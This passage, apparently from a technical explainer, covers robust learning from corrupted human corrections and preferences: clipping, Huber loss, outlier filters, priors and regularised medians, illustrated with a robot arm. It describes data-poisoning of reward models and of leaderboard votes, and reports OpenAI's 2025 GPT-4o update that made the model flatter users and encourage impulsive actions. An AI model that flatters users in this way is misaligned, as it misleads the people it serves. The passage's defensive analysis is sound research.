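The guarantee that the weights stay finite covers only added data. Someone who can alter existing comparisons can make the weights infinite by removing all disagreement. In the example, changing the 12 choices that went against the majority would do this. Every choice would then favour the safer path, and the fit would keep improving as the weight grew. According to Croux and colleagues, Andreas Christmann showed in 1994 that the number of replacements needed is the same for every sensible estimator, so a more robust fitting method would not raise it.

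A reward model that broke by shrinking would give good and bad answers nearly the same score. A chatbot trained on those scores would get almost no guidance from them, so its behaviour would depend on whatever else the training rewards. The theorem assumes fixed features, whereas a neural network learns its own, so it does not show that a few comparisons could break a large reward model this way. It does suggest that engineers can check for this failure by watching whether the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers narrows on a set of comparisons they trust.

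Much smaller disturbances can reverse a decision between two close options. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors vote on answers from pairs of language models, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes that most affected the ranking and refitted it without them. Dropping 0.003% of the votes changed which model came first. When the leading models' scores are almost equal, a very small change in the scores can reverse their order. A designer therefore can't use the breakdown point, which measures how much bad data it takes to make an estimate worthless, to predict when the system will start choosing differently.

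### Guarantees for corrupted preference data

The standard logistic fit has a breakdown point of zero, but other ways of learning from preferences can tolerate a fixed share of bad data. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2026), Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues consider an attacker who inspects a finished dataset of comparisons and alters a fraction ε of them, changing the choices, the features of the paths or both.

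Their learner looks for the weights that best explain a share 1 − ε of the comparisons, and ignores the rest. It alternates between picking the comparisons that the current weights explain best and refitting the weights to those. This would discard the single contrary choice in the table, for instance, which fits far worse than any other. If the data still leave several sets of weights plausible, the learner picks behaviour that does well even under the least favourable set.

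How well this works depends on coverage, which is how much the comparisons vary along each direction in feature space. If coverage in every direction is at least five times the corruption level ε, on the scale that Mandal and colleagues use, their bound on the reward lost through corruption grows almost in proportion to ε. Under weaker assumptions, their bounds grow with the square root or the fourth root of ε. Reducing ε a hundredfold would shrink the near-proportional bound about a hundredfold, the square-root bound tenfold and the fourth-root bound about threefold.

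These results show how the harm scales but don't predict its size. With full coverage, the bound also contains the cube of the number of steps in a path, which is 125,000 for 50 steps. The proofs assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and Mandal and colleagues leave fine-tuning language models to future work.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantees to several agents with different objectives, such as autonomous vehicles sharing a road. Each comparison records one preference per agent, and an attacker may alter a fraction ε of the records, for any ε below one half. The paper measures failure by the Nash gap, which is the sum over all agents of how much each could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The gap is zero in a Nash equilibrium.

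With good coverage in every direction, the bound on the gap again grows almost in proportion to ε. If the data cover only an equilibrium and the situations that arise when one agent departs from it, the bound grows with the square root of ε. It also grows with the number of agents. Finding these strategies is computationally impractical, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for a looser kind of equilibrium. Its bound also grows with the square root of ε.

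Other guarantees are stated in terms of the number of corrupted labels rather than their share. Examples appear in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* by Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) and *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* by Ni and Lai (2026).

### When the majority is wrong

All these safeguards need good corrections to outnumber bad ones on each feature that matters, and a low overall share of bad corrections does not ensure this. If 990 of 1,000 comparisons concern the laptop and ten concern height, an attacker who alters the ten height comparisons, 1% of the data, can control everything the robot learns about height. The coverage condition in Mandal and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases.

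The share of bad corrections among those the robot receives, ε in the drift calculation, can also change over time. Once an arm has learned its task well, people have little reason to push it, so accidental knocks may make up most of the remaining corrections. This can push ε above one half even if the knocks become no more frequent.

The assumption also fails when most people sincerely prefer something the designer does not want the system to learn. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

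OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI had earlier written in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

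OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the update included several changes, so the ratings were probably not the only cause. But limits on individual corrections would not have been enough, because a thumbs-up for a flattering answer is small, sincere and ordinary feedback. If everyone's ratings lean the same way by an amount b, the clipped learner settles at θ* + b even without an attacker, and the median rating shifts by b too. A filter for outliers might even have removed the ratings of the few users who objected to the flattery.

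OpenAI's user tests had the same weakness. Before the release, the company tried the model on a small number of people and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used it. These users seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking releases based on such expert judgements, even when the user tests look good.

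## Capping the size of each update

A cap on the size of each update does nothing against a majority that errs in the same direction, but it works well against the accidental shove. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Compute the proposed change, which for the basic update is the feature difference ΔΦ.
2. Compare its length ‖ΔΦ‖ with a threshold c.
3. If it is longer than c, shrink it to length c without changing its direction.
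4. Multiply the result by the step size α and add it to the weights.

Machine-learning researchers call this clipping. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, write steps 2 and 3 as one formula:

clip(v) = min(1, c/‖v‖) · v

In the arm example, let c = 3. An ordinary correction, (2, 0), has length 2, so it still raises the laptop weight by 0.2. The shove, (−15, 4), has length 15.5 and shrinks to about (−2.9, 0.77). It now lowers the laptop weight by 0.29 instead of 1.5 and raises the height weight by 0.08 instead of 0.4. If the laptop weight was 1.0 before the shove, it is 0.71 afterward, so the arm still avoids laptops. Two ordinary corrections are enough to restore the weight, compared with eight after the uncapped update.

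With the cap, a single update moves the weights by at most αc = 0.3. On a path of 50 steps, the worst possible correction now counts as much as 1.5 ordinary ones, down from 35.

It is safer to add up the changes over a whole contact and clip the total than to clip each time step separately. A real arm updates its weights at every time step of contact, so with per-step clipping, a shove that lasts ten steps could still lower the laptop weight by 2.9.

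The same goes for systems that average many corrections before updating. Suppose a batch holds nine ordinary corrections and the shove. Their average is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so a cap of 3 on the average changes nothing, even though the shove has cancelled most of the other nine corrections. Clipping each correction before averaging gives about (1.5, 0.08). Clipping the gradient of the whole batch, as engineers usually do to keep neural network training stable, therefore doesn't limit the influence of one correction. Methods that protect the privacy of individuals do limit it, because they clip each person's contribution.

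### Clipping each weight, or keeping only the sign

A designer can also clip each feature separately, or use a sign update, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction of the correction, whatever the correction's size. That amount is 0.2 in the table, so that the ordinary correction has the same effect under every rule.

| Rule | Effect of the shove on (laptop, height) | Ordinary corrections needed to restore the laptop weight |
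|---|---|---|
| No cap | (−1.5, +0.4) | 8 |
| Whole vector clipped at 3 | (−0.29, +0.08) | 2 |
| Each feature clipped at 3 | (−0.30, +0.30) | 2 |
| Sign only | (−0.20, +0.20) | 1 |

Clipping each feature separately changes the direction of the update. The shove was mostly a correction about the laptop, but after clipping it counts equally as a correction about height. With N features, the total change can also be up to √N times the threshold.

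The sign update limits large corrections most tightly, but it magnifies small ones. If someone moves the cup away from the laptop and accidentally lowers it slightly, producing a feature change of (2, −0.01), both weights change by 0.2. Real pushes usually disturb several features slightly, so a sign update needs at least a threshold below which a feature counts as unchanged.

### Huber's loss

Clipping also has an interpretation as a choice of loss. The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises, and a learner moves its weights the opposite way. Huber's loss, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, treats a residual r as follows:

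½r² if |r| ≤ B, and B|r| − ½B² otherwise

The slope of Huber's loss equals the residual r when r is between −B and B, and stays at B or −B beyond that range. The rule from the previous section, θ ← θ + η·clip(y − θ), therefore takes gradient steps on this loss. With B = 1, the estimate that minimises the loss for Hampel's sleep data stays at 1.40 when the tenth number changes from 4.6 to 46, and falls to 1.11 when it changes to −46. Either change moves the mean by more than 4.

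When the learner uses features, Huber's loss limits the effect of a large residual but not of a large feature difference, because the learner still multiplies the clipped residual by ΔΦ. In the earlier example where squared error lowered the laptop weight by 42, Huber's loss with B = 1 would lower it by 2, and clipping the whole gradient at length 3 would lower it by 0.3. Menon, Rawat and colleagues proved in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (2020) that, for models that score by a weighted sum, clipping the whole gradient is equivalent to using a Huber-like loss whose threshold shrinks as the features grow. Clipping at length 3 caps the slope of the loss at 1.5 for a feature difference of length 2, and at 0.15 for one of length 20.

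Clipping gives little protection against label flips, because most of them produce updates of ordinary size. The careless click in the first section lowered the laptop weight by 0.176, which is below the cap of 0.3. Menon and colleagues also proved that losses clipped in Huber's way can fail on some datasets that a linear rule can classify perfectly. After random label flips are added, the best linear rule under the clipped loss is no better than guessing. The clipped loss keeps rising in a straight line, so a flipped label has the maximum influence however badly it fits, and a few with high leverage can outweigh the rest. They propose clipping a different part of the calculation so that the loss levels off.

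### Passive-aggressive updates

Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006), in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, start from what each example should achieve. Their learner classifies examples one at a time and wants the correct answer to win by a margin of at least 1. In terms of corrections, the margin is θ·ΔΦ and the loss is

loss = max{0, 1 − θ·ΔΦ}

If the loss is zero, the learner is passive and leaves the weights alone. Otherwise it is aggressive and makes the smallest change to the weights that brings the loss to zero. That change is

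θ ← θ + τΔΦ, with τ = loss/‖ΔΦ‖²

A single mislabelled example can therefore throw the weights far off. To soften the update, Crammer and colleagues let the learner fall short of the margin at a price C per unit of shortfall, which changes the multiplier to

τ = min{C, loss/‖ΔΦ‖²}

This version is called PA-I. In PA-II, the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, and τ = loss/(‖ΔΦ‖² + 1/(2C)). The table shows how much the laptop weight changes for an arm with weights (1, 0) when C = 0.1.

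| Correction | Original rule | PA-I | PA-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gentle push the wrong way, (−2, 0) | −1.5 | −0.2 | −0.67 |
| Shove, (−15, 4) | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.98 |

Under the original rule, a gentle push the wrong way does more damage than the shove, because a small feature difference needs a large change in the weights to reach the full margin. Capping the multiplier at C prevents this. The cap doesn't affect the shove, because its multiplier is only 0.066.

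C limits only the multiplier on the update. The distance the weights move is the smaller of C‖ΔΦ‖ and loss/‖ΔΦ‖, and the second quantity is at most ‖θ‖ + 1/‖ΔΦ‖. When the feature difference is large, the main limit is therefore the length of the current weights, so one correction can cancel nearly everything the arm has learned. To guarantee a maximum change of 0.3 on a path of 50 steps, where ‖ΔΦ‖ can reach 70.7, the designer would have to set C to about 0.004. An ordinary correction would then move an untrained arm's weights by less than 0.01. Directly clipping the length of the update avoids this problem.

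Crammer and colleagues also bounded how many mistakes PA-I makes compared with any fixed weights u. If no example is longer than R, the number is at most

max{R², 1/C} · (‖u‖² + 2C × total loss of u)

The total loss of u includes its losses on mislabelled examples. Lowering C reduces how much these losses add to the bound until C reaches 1/R². Below that, the bound is ‖u‖²/C plus twice the total loss, so lowering C further increases the bound.

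### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold distorts fewer honest corrections but lets larger errors through. Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026) balance these effects in *Clipped or Unclipped?* for learners that average their weights over many noisy updates. Their threshold grows in proportion to N^(1/p), where N is the number of updates and a larger p means that extreme values are rarer. Making a hundred times as many updates raises the threshold tenfold when p = 2 and about threefold when p = 4. The threshold can rise because a single extreme value has less effect on a longer average.

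Raising the threshold over time suits large datasets with non-adversarial noise better than it suits a robot arm. If the arm learns with a constant step size, the hundredth shove can move its objective as far as the first, so raising the threshold would gradually remove its protection. A designer could instead record the sizes of corrections in supervised sessions and set the threshold a little above the usual ones, since a tighter cap would weaken honest corrections as much as bad ones.

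Clipping is not always worthwhile. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that in a simple one-weight problem with bell-curve noise, any fixed clipping threshold makes the averaged estimate less precise in the long run. In their click-prediction experiment, clipping reduced the largest errors after a moderate number of updates but did worse than no clipping after more updates.

### When honest corrections are skewed

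Clipping also shifts the learned objective if honest corrections are skewed. Suppose nine people in ten point to a laptop weight of 0.5, and one in ten, who have perhaps lost a laptop to a spilled drink, point to 5.5. The average is 1. A learner that clips residuals at B settles where the two groups' pulls cancel:

0.9(θ − 0.5) = 0.1B, so θ = 0.5 + B/9

This holds for B up to 4.5, where the learner reaches the average. With B = 1, the learner settles at 0.61. As B approaches zero, it settles at 0.5, the median, where a sign update also settles. More corrections don't change where it settles. Whether settling away from the average is an error depends on whether the designer wants to account for how strongly the minority feels, which the average does, unlike the median.

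According to Koloskova and colleagues, if every update is exact, clipping only slows the learner down, because updates shrink near the right answer and eventually fall below the clipping threshold, c. If updates are noisy, clipping can make the learner drift away from the right answer even if it starts there. The researchers measured the error as the length of the average gradient where the learner ends up. They proved that in the worst case, however small the step size, this error remains on the order of the smaller of σ and σ²/c, where σ is the size of the noise. Once c is larger than σ, doubling c halves this error.

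The bias disappears when the noise is symmetric. *Nonlinear Stochastic Gradient Descent and Heavy-tailed Noise* (2024) covers a broad family of update rules. It allows some asymmetric noise, but in that case it guarantees only that the learner gets close to a solution. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) found that gradients on real datasets tend to be symmetric, which keeps the bias small. This may not hold for physical corrections, because people push an arm away from a laptop much more often than towards it. Koloskova and colleagues also point to evidence that under-represented groups of examples have larger gradients, so clipping affects them more.

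### Thresholds that adapt to the data

Designers often don't know in advance how large honest corrections will be, so they may let the system set its own threshold. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025) explain in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* that the largest correction seen so far is a bad threshold, because one enormous correction raises it for all later ones.

A percentile is harder to manipulate. If the threshold is the 90th percentile of the lengths of past corrections, an attacker needs to supply more than 10% of the corrections to raise it at will. An attacker who supplies more than 90% could also push it towards zero, so that the system barely responds to honest people. If the threshold is the median, the attacker needs more than half of the corrections to move it at will in either direction, but about half of all honest corrections are clipped.

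*Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) solves the problem by assuming there are at most k outliers. Its filter keeps a list of the k + 1 largest gradients so far, including the current one, and ignores the current gradient if it is more than twice as long as the shortest on the list. At least one gradient on the list is not an outlier, so the shortest is no longer than G, the length of the longest gradient that is not an outlier. Any gradient that passes the filter is therefore at most 2G long.

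If the arm used this filter with k = 2, it would ignore the first two corrections, because the list starts filled with zeros. After a few ordinary corrections, the list would be 2, 2, 2. A shove of length 15.5 would change it to 2, 2, 15.5, and since 15.5 is more than twice 2, the arm would ignore the shove. It would ignore a second one too. A third would pass because the list would then contain only shoves, but three outliers break the assumption that there are at most two.

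Ignoring a shove completely also helps learners that shrink their steps after large gradients, as many popular methods do. One common rule divides the step by the square root of the sum of all squared gradient lengths. After ten ordinary corrections, letting one shove through would cut the next step to 38% of its size, and the arm would learn more slowly from everyone afterwards.

### What outliers cost

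To measure how well the filter works, van Erven and colleagues consider a learner that picks weights θₜ in each round and then sees a loss fₜ. The loss must be convex, which means bowl-shaped or straight, and the weights must stay within a bounded region. Regret is how much more loss the learner suffers in total than some fixed weights u. Robust regret counts only the set S of rounds that are not outliers:

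R(u, S) = Σ [fₜ(θₜ) − fₜ(u)], summed over the rounds t in S

The learner doesn't know which rounds those are. With the filter and a standard gradient method, its robust regret after T rounds is at most

2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2)

where D is the greatest distance between two permitted sets of weights. The size of the outliers doesn't appear in the bound. For 10,000 rounds, ten outliers raise it by about a quarter, and a hundred roughly triple it. The honest gradients that the filter wrongly ignores add little, because the shortest entry on the list must at least double with every k + 1 rounds ignored.

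The regret caused by outliers grows in proportion to k, and van Erven and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid this. Suppose a single weight receives corrections of equal size, each pushing it up or down at random with equal probability. Afterwards, an adversary labels either all the upward or all the downward corrections among the first k as outliers. About k/2 of them remain, all pointing the same way, and a fixed weight at that end of the range would have done well on every one. The learner could not have known which end that would be, so its expected robust regret is at least DGk/4.

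If a constant fraction of rounds are outliers, k grows with T, so the average regret per round need not shrink to zero. Assuming that the rounds are independent and follow the same distribution doesn't help, because the coin flips already satisfy that assumption.

If we also assume that the outliers are exactly the longest gradients, such as the top 10%, the learner can estimate the cut-off from past gradients and accept only those that are almost certain to be below it. The extra regret over T rounds then grows at most roughly with √(T ln T), so it becomes negligible per round. But this assumption excludes the gentle attacker, whose short pushes count as honest. It also requires gradients that don't depend on the learner's weights, whereas people push a robot arm because of what it is doing, which does depend on them.

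Van Erven and colleagues have a version that better fits preferences between two outputs. It requires only that the feature differences be independent draws from one distribution, and the people choosing can behave in any way. A designer can meet this requirement by picking the pairs at random. The filter then removes pairs with extreme feature differences, but an ordinary pair with a flipped label still counts as a sound round.

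### Later online methods

Zhang and Cutkosky drop the requirement that the weights stay within a bounded region. Some learners for this setting take rapidly growing steps to reach distant answers. This makes them fragile, and capping the size of each gradient does not limit how far their weights move. In one simulation, reversing 20 of 400 gradients sent the weight exponentially far from the right answer. Clipping would have made no difference, because the reversed gradients were as long as the others.

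Their method therefore combines clipping with a penalty on large weights. If the designer knows G, the regret grows with √T + k, which they proved is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. If G is unknown, the method starts with a low threshold and raises it only after k + 1 gradients have exceeded it, since at least one of those must be uncorrupted. Until then it also clips some uncorrupted gradients, which adds to the regret.

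Both methods need a value for k. Barik, Krishna and Tan (2024), in *LEARN*, avoid this by replacing each round's loss f with

g = −a log(e^(−f/a) + b)

where a and b are positive constants. The new loss follows f closely near its minimum and levels off further away, so an extreme outlier has almost no pull. If f is ½r², a = 1 and b = 0.1, a residual of 1 pulls with a strength of 0.86, a residual of 3 with 0.30 and a residual of 5 with 0.0002. Under Huber's loss with B = 1, all three would pull with a strength of 1.

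Barik and colleagues proved that, for losses that curve upwards in every direction, the regret on clean rounds still grows only in proportion to k, even if the right answer changes over time. Their analysis assumes a limit on the loss in clean rounds, and one of its constants grows exponentially with that limit divided by a. The guarantee is therefore weak if honest people sometimes disagree strongly with the current weights, and in that case the learner would largely ignore their corrections too.

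## Step size and prior strength

A smaller step size shortens every update by the same factor, whereas clipping shortens only the largest ones. Changing the step size therefore cannot reduce the effect of a shove relative to that of an ordinary correction. The step size determines how much weight people's corrections have relative to the assumptions the designer made before anyone pushed the arm.

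### The step size as a prior

Losey and colleagues derive the basic update from Bayes' rule. After a correction, the probability of a set of weights is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood, which is how probable the correction would be if those weights were right.

Their prior is a bell curve around the starting weights θ₀, with variance α for each weight:

P(θ) ∝ e^(−‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2α))

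The likelihood comes from their assumption that better corrections are exponentially more likely. To calculate it exactly, the robot would have to add up terms for every path the person might have preferred, which takes too long while the arm is moving. Losey and colleagues approximate this total near the robot's own path. The charge for effort doesn't depend on θ, so the approximate likelihood depends on the weights only through

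e^(θ·ΔΦ)

If the corrections are independent, their likelihoods multiply. After t corrections, the logarithm of the probability of θ is, up to a constant,

θ·(ΔΦ₁ + … + ΔΦₜ) − ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2α)

The robot uses the most probable weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives

θ = θ₀ + α(ΔΦ₁ + … + ΔΦₜ)

so each new correction adds αΔΦ, which is the basic update. The step size is the variance of the prior.

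The step size α therefore sets both how fast the arm learns and how unsure the designer claims to be about the starting weights. With α = 0.1, the standard deviation of the prior is about 0.32. If the laptop weight starts at zero, a value of 1 is more than three standard deviations away, and few designers would consider that value so unlikely. In practice, designers choose α for its effect on the arm. In one simulation, Losey and colleagues set α so that the first update matched another learner's.

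The approximate log-likelihood is linear in θ, so multiplying the bell curve by the likelihood shifts it without narrowing it. Because of this approximation, the variance is still α after a hundred corrections, and the hundredth correction counts as much as the first. The logistic rule for choices between two outputs keeps the total that Losey and colleagues approximate, so its log-likelihood is curved. In the earlier example, where the model gives an 88% probability to the path further from the laptop, a Bayesian learner would reduce the variance of the laptop weight from 0.1 to about 0.096 after one choice.

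### What a smaller step achieves

If the designer halves α to 0.05, the shove lowers the laptop weight by 0.75 instead of 1.5. But an ordinary correction then raises it by only 0.1, so undoing the shove still takes eight ordinary corrections.

A smaller step also does little to protect what people taught the arm earlier. Five ordinary corrections and the shove add up to (−5, 4), so a laptop weight that starts at zero ends at −0.5 with the original step and −0.25 with the halved one. Both values reward paths close to the laptop. A smaller step does protect the designer's starting weights, because they are the only part of the estimate that α doesn't multiply. If the designer had set the laptop weight to 1.0, the shove alone would lower it to 0.25 with the halved step, and the arm would still avoid laptops.

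A smaller step size η reduces how much the estimate θ wanders under random error. Suppose θ follows the fixed-step rule θ ← θ + η(y − θ), and the values y that people point to scatter around the right one with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate never settles completely, and its long-run standard deviation is √(η/(2 − η)).

| Step η | Long-run scatter of the estimate | Corrections needed to close 90% of a gap |
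|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 230 |

Halving the scatter requires a step about a quarter as large, so the arm needs about four times as many corrections to learn anything new.

A smaller step also gives other people more time to object. If the designer halves η from 0.1 to 0.05, the careless visitor needs twenty clipped pushes instead of ten to move the laptop weight from 1 to 0, and somebody may notice that the arm is passing closer to the laptop than before. A smaller step only delays a patient attacker, because the clipped learner settles at the same bias whatever the step size.

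### Steps that shrink with experience

If the right weight stays the same, a later correction should move the estimate less than an early one, because there is already more evidence to set against it. One way to arrange this is to treat the starting value θ₀ as the average of n₀ earlier observations. After t corrections, the estimate is then

θₜ = (n₀θ₀ + y₁ + … + yₜ)/(n₀ + t)

which the robot can compute one correction at a time:

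θ ← θ + (y − θ)/(n₀ + t)

Bayes' rule gives the same formula when the prior and the errors in the corrections are both Gaussian. In that case, n₀ is the variance of the error in one correction divided by the variance of the prior. With n₀ = 9, the first step is 1/10 and the 91st is 1/100.

The prior matters most at the start. With n₀ = 1, the first correction moves the estimate halfway to the value it indicates, and with n₀ = 9 it moves it a tenth of the way. Later, the accumulated corrections limit movement more than the prior does. After ten thousand honest corrections, ten clipped bad ones in a row move the weight by about 0.001, compared with 1 under a fixed step of 0.1.

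The same inertia slows the estimate's response when someone changes their mind. Once n₀ + t has reached 100, it takes 100 new corrections to move the estimate halfway to a new value and 900 to move it nine-tenths of the way. With a fixed step of 0.1, these moves take 7 and 22 corrections. A robot arm that passes from one owner to another could therefore follow the first owner's wishes for a very long time. The designer can restart the count for each new owner, but then anyone who can trigger a restart can also move the estimate in large steps.

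### A Kalman filter for corrections

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, let the robot calculate its step sizes from its own uncertainty. They use a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is what the person wants, and each corrected path is a noisy measurement of it. The update is

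θ ← θ + KΔΦ

which is the basic update with a matrix K, the gain, in place of α.

The calculation is easiest to follow for one weight whose feature changes by one unit when the weight does. Let P be the variance of the current estimate, N the variance of the error in a correction, and M the variance of any change in the person's preferences since the last correction. Then

K = (P + M)/(P + M + N)

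and after the correction, P becomes (1 − K)(P + M).

If preferences never change, M is zero and the step size shrinks with each correction. With P = 1 and N = 9, the step sizes are 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, as they would be with a prior equivalent to nine observations. Losey and O'Malley include M because people may not know precisely what they want. A positive M also keeps the step size from falling to zero. With N = 9, the step size settles at about 0.01 if M = 0.001 and at 0.1 if M = 0.1. A fixed step size of 0.1 therefore makes sense if the designer expects the right weight to drift by about 0.32 between corrections, which is a lot for a weight of about 1.

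With several features, each weight can have its own step size. Suppose N = 1 for both features, and the variance is 0.01 for the laptop weight and 1 for the table weight. A correction then moves the table weight about fifty times as far as the laptop weight for the same feature difference. It would therefore change a weight that people have rarely corrected much more than one the robot has already learned well.

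The gain takes no account of how strange a correction looks. The robot can work out how much its uncertainty will fall before the person has touched the arm, and Losey and O'Malley exploit this by letting the robot choose scenes in which a correction would be most informative. But it also means that a shove reduces the robot's uncertainty as much as a careful correction in the same scene would, so the corrections that should repair the damage get smaller steps. (Weighted versions of the filter do respond to a poor fit.)

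Losey and O'Malley tested the filter on a simulated arm that carried coffee and had to learn its user's preferences about a laptop and a table. The 48 scenes varied the starting point and the positions of the two objects. The simulated user moved only the point on the path that was furthest from where it should be, a biased kind of correction that violates the filter's assumptions. Across 100 runs, the filter learned faster than the basic update. Letting the robot choose the scenes helped most when it began with a good estimate of one weight and a poor estimate of the other.

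At each iteration of this comparison, Losey and O'Malley set the basic update's step to the filter's average gain at that point, so the steps of both methods changed at the same average rate. The filter's advantage must therefore come mainly from distributing the steps differently among the features. Every simulated correction was an attempt to improve the path, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter works under shoves or attacks.

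### When a prior limits influence

If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, a stronger prior reduces a correction's influence but does not cap it. A correction that is 1,000 too high moves the estimate by an extra 1,000/(n₀ + t), and a more extreme correction moves it further. The filter also has no cap, because its update is proportional to ΔΦ.

To limit how far one correction can move a weight θ, the designer also has to bound how much that correction can change the slope of the log-probability with respect to θ. Call this bound g. The prior contributes −(θ − θ₀)/α to the slope, which changes by 1/α for every unit that θ moves, so moving θ by αg is enough for the prior to cancel a change of g. If the other corrections' terms in the log-probability are straight or curve downwards, a new correction can therefore move the most probable value of θ by at most αg, however many corrections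 came before.

With normally distributed errors, the slope grows with the residual, so no finite g exists. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and exponential tails, and its slope has the same size however large the residual is.

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, prove a limit of this kind for preferences. In their models, people compare two items and may also say how much better one is, with a number between −r and r. Each item has its own score, with a bell-curve prior of variance σ² around zero. Adding, removing or changing one comparison then moves the whole list of scores by a length of at most

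4√2 · r · σ²

With r = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the limit is about 0.57. It grows without bound as the prior gets weaker. If people may enter any number and the model assumes normally distributed errors, there is no limit, even with a strong prior. Fageot and colleagues consider this important for online platforms, where misclicks are very common.

For the arm, the same reasoning limits the influence of a choice between two paths to α‖ΔΦ‖ when the robot refits a logistic model with its prior. This guarantee is weaker than the one for items with separate scores, because paths share features and ‖ΔΦ‖ can be large. Comparing two items with separate scores always changes their two scores in opposite directions, so no comparison has extra leverage.

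### The quadratically regularised median

A designer may want to limit the combined effect of all of one person's corrections. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) defines a way of combining people's scores as L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one person's entire input changes each result by at most L. F attackers together can then change a result by at most F·L. The guarantee has to hold for every possible set of inputs, including very small ones.

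The mean doesn't limit one person's influence on a weight, since a single score can move it anywhere. The median doesn't reliably limit it either, despite its breakdown point of one half. If only one person has scored a weight, that score is the median. One person can also have a large effect in a large group. Suppose a thousand people want a weight of 0, a thousand want 1, and the designer resolves ties towards 0. One more vote for 1 moves the median from 0 to 1.

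Allouah and colleagues fix this with the quadratically regularised median, which is the value z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θₙ|

where θₙ is the score from person n. The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards zero, like a spring that gets stiffer as L gets smaller.

At the minimum, the pulls balance. Each person whose score is above z pulls upwards with strength 1, each person below pulls downwards with strength 1, and the spring pulls back with strength z/L. If nobody's score is exactly z, this gives

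z = L × (number of people above z − number of people below z)

Adding one person changes the total pull by at most 1. The spring's pull changes by 1 when z moves by L, so that person can move z by at most L.

With L = 0.1, the first person who asks for a weight of 1 moves the result from 0 to 0.1. The second moves it to 0.2, and it takes ten such people to bring it to 1. If three attackers then each demand −1,000, the result falls to 0.7. If twenty people had asked for 1 instead of ten, the three attackers would not have moved the result at all.

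The table shows the effect on Hampel's sleep data. The prior in the second column is centred on zero and worth ten measurements.

| Tenth number | Mean | Mean with a bell-curve prior | Quadratically regularised median, L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 0.59 | 0.7 |
| 4.6 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.8 |
| 46 | 5.72 | 2.86 | 0.8 |
| −46 | −3.48 | −1.74 | 0.6 |

The prior halves the swings of the mean, while the regularised median never moves by more than 0.1. However, the regularised median is well below the ordinary median of 1.3, because nine or ten measurements are too few to overcome the pull towards zero. The number of people needed to move the result a given distance is proportional to 1/L. The video-recommendation platform Tournesol uses L = 0.1, which, according to *Solidago* (2022), means that it cannot recommend a video until at least three people have contributed.

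The regularised median is also a Bayesian estimate. *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa, 2026) shows that it is the most probable value given a Gaussian prior and Laplace-distributed observations. The centre of the prior, which the paper calls the anchor, doesn't have to be zero. The anchor stays fixed when everyone's scores shift, so the earlier limit of one half on the breakdown point doesn't apply.

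Bonnet-Weill and colleagues also divide a fixed total weight among everyone instead of giving each person a full vote, so the whole group has limited influence. In their version, the result always stays within L/2 of the anchor, even if a million people agree on a value further away. This protects against an attacker who creates a million accounts, but it also prevents a million honest people from moving the result beyond that limit.

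A different estimate from Allouah and colleagues partly avoids this problem. It computes a regularised median, clips everyone's scores to a range around it, and averages the clipped scores. The range widens as more people vote, but each person's share of the average shrinks at the same rate, so nobody can move the result by more than L. Once enough people have voted, the range includes all the scores and the result is the ordinary mean. In the earlier example of a group split between laptop weights of 0.5 and 5.5, this estimate with L = 0.1 is certain to reach the average of 1 once 440 people have voted.

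### Ruling out some weights altogether

A prior can also give some weights a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so no correction can make those weights probable. If the designer limits the laptop weight to between 0 and 2, the robot can apply the basic update and move any result outside this range to the nearest end. The shove then takes the weight from 1.0 to 0 instead of −0.5. The arm no longer avoids laptops but doesn't seek them out, and five ordinary corrections restore the original weight.

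Bounding the weight limits where the estimate can end up but not how fast it gets there, since one large correction can still move the weight from 2 to 0. It also makes some honest corrections useless. If a person wants the cup next to the laptop so they can reach it while typing, the arm won't learn that preference no matter how many times they push it.

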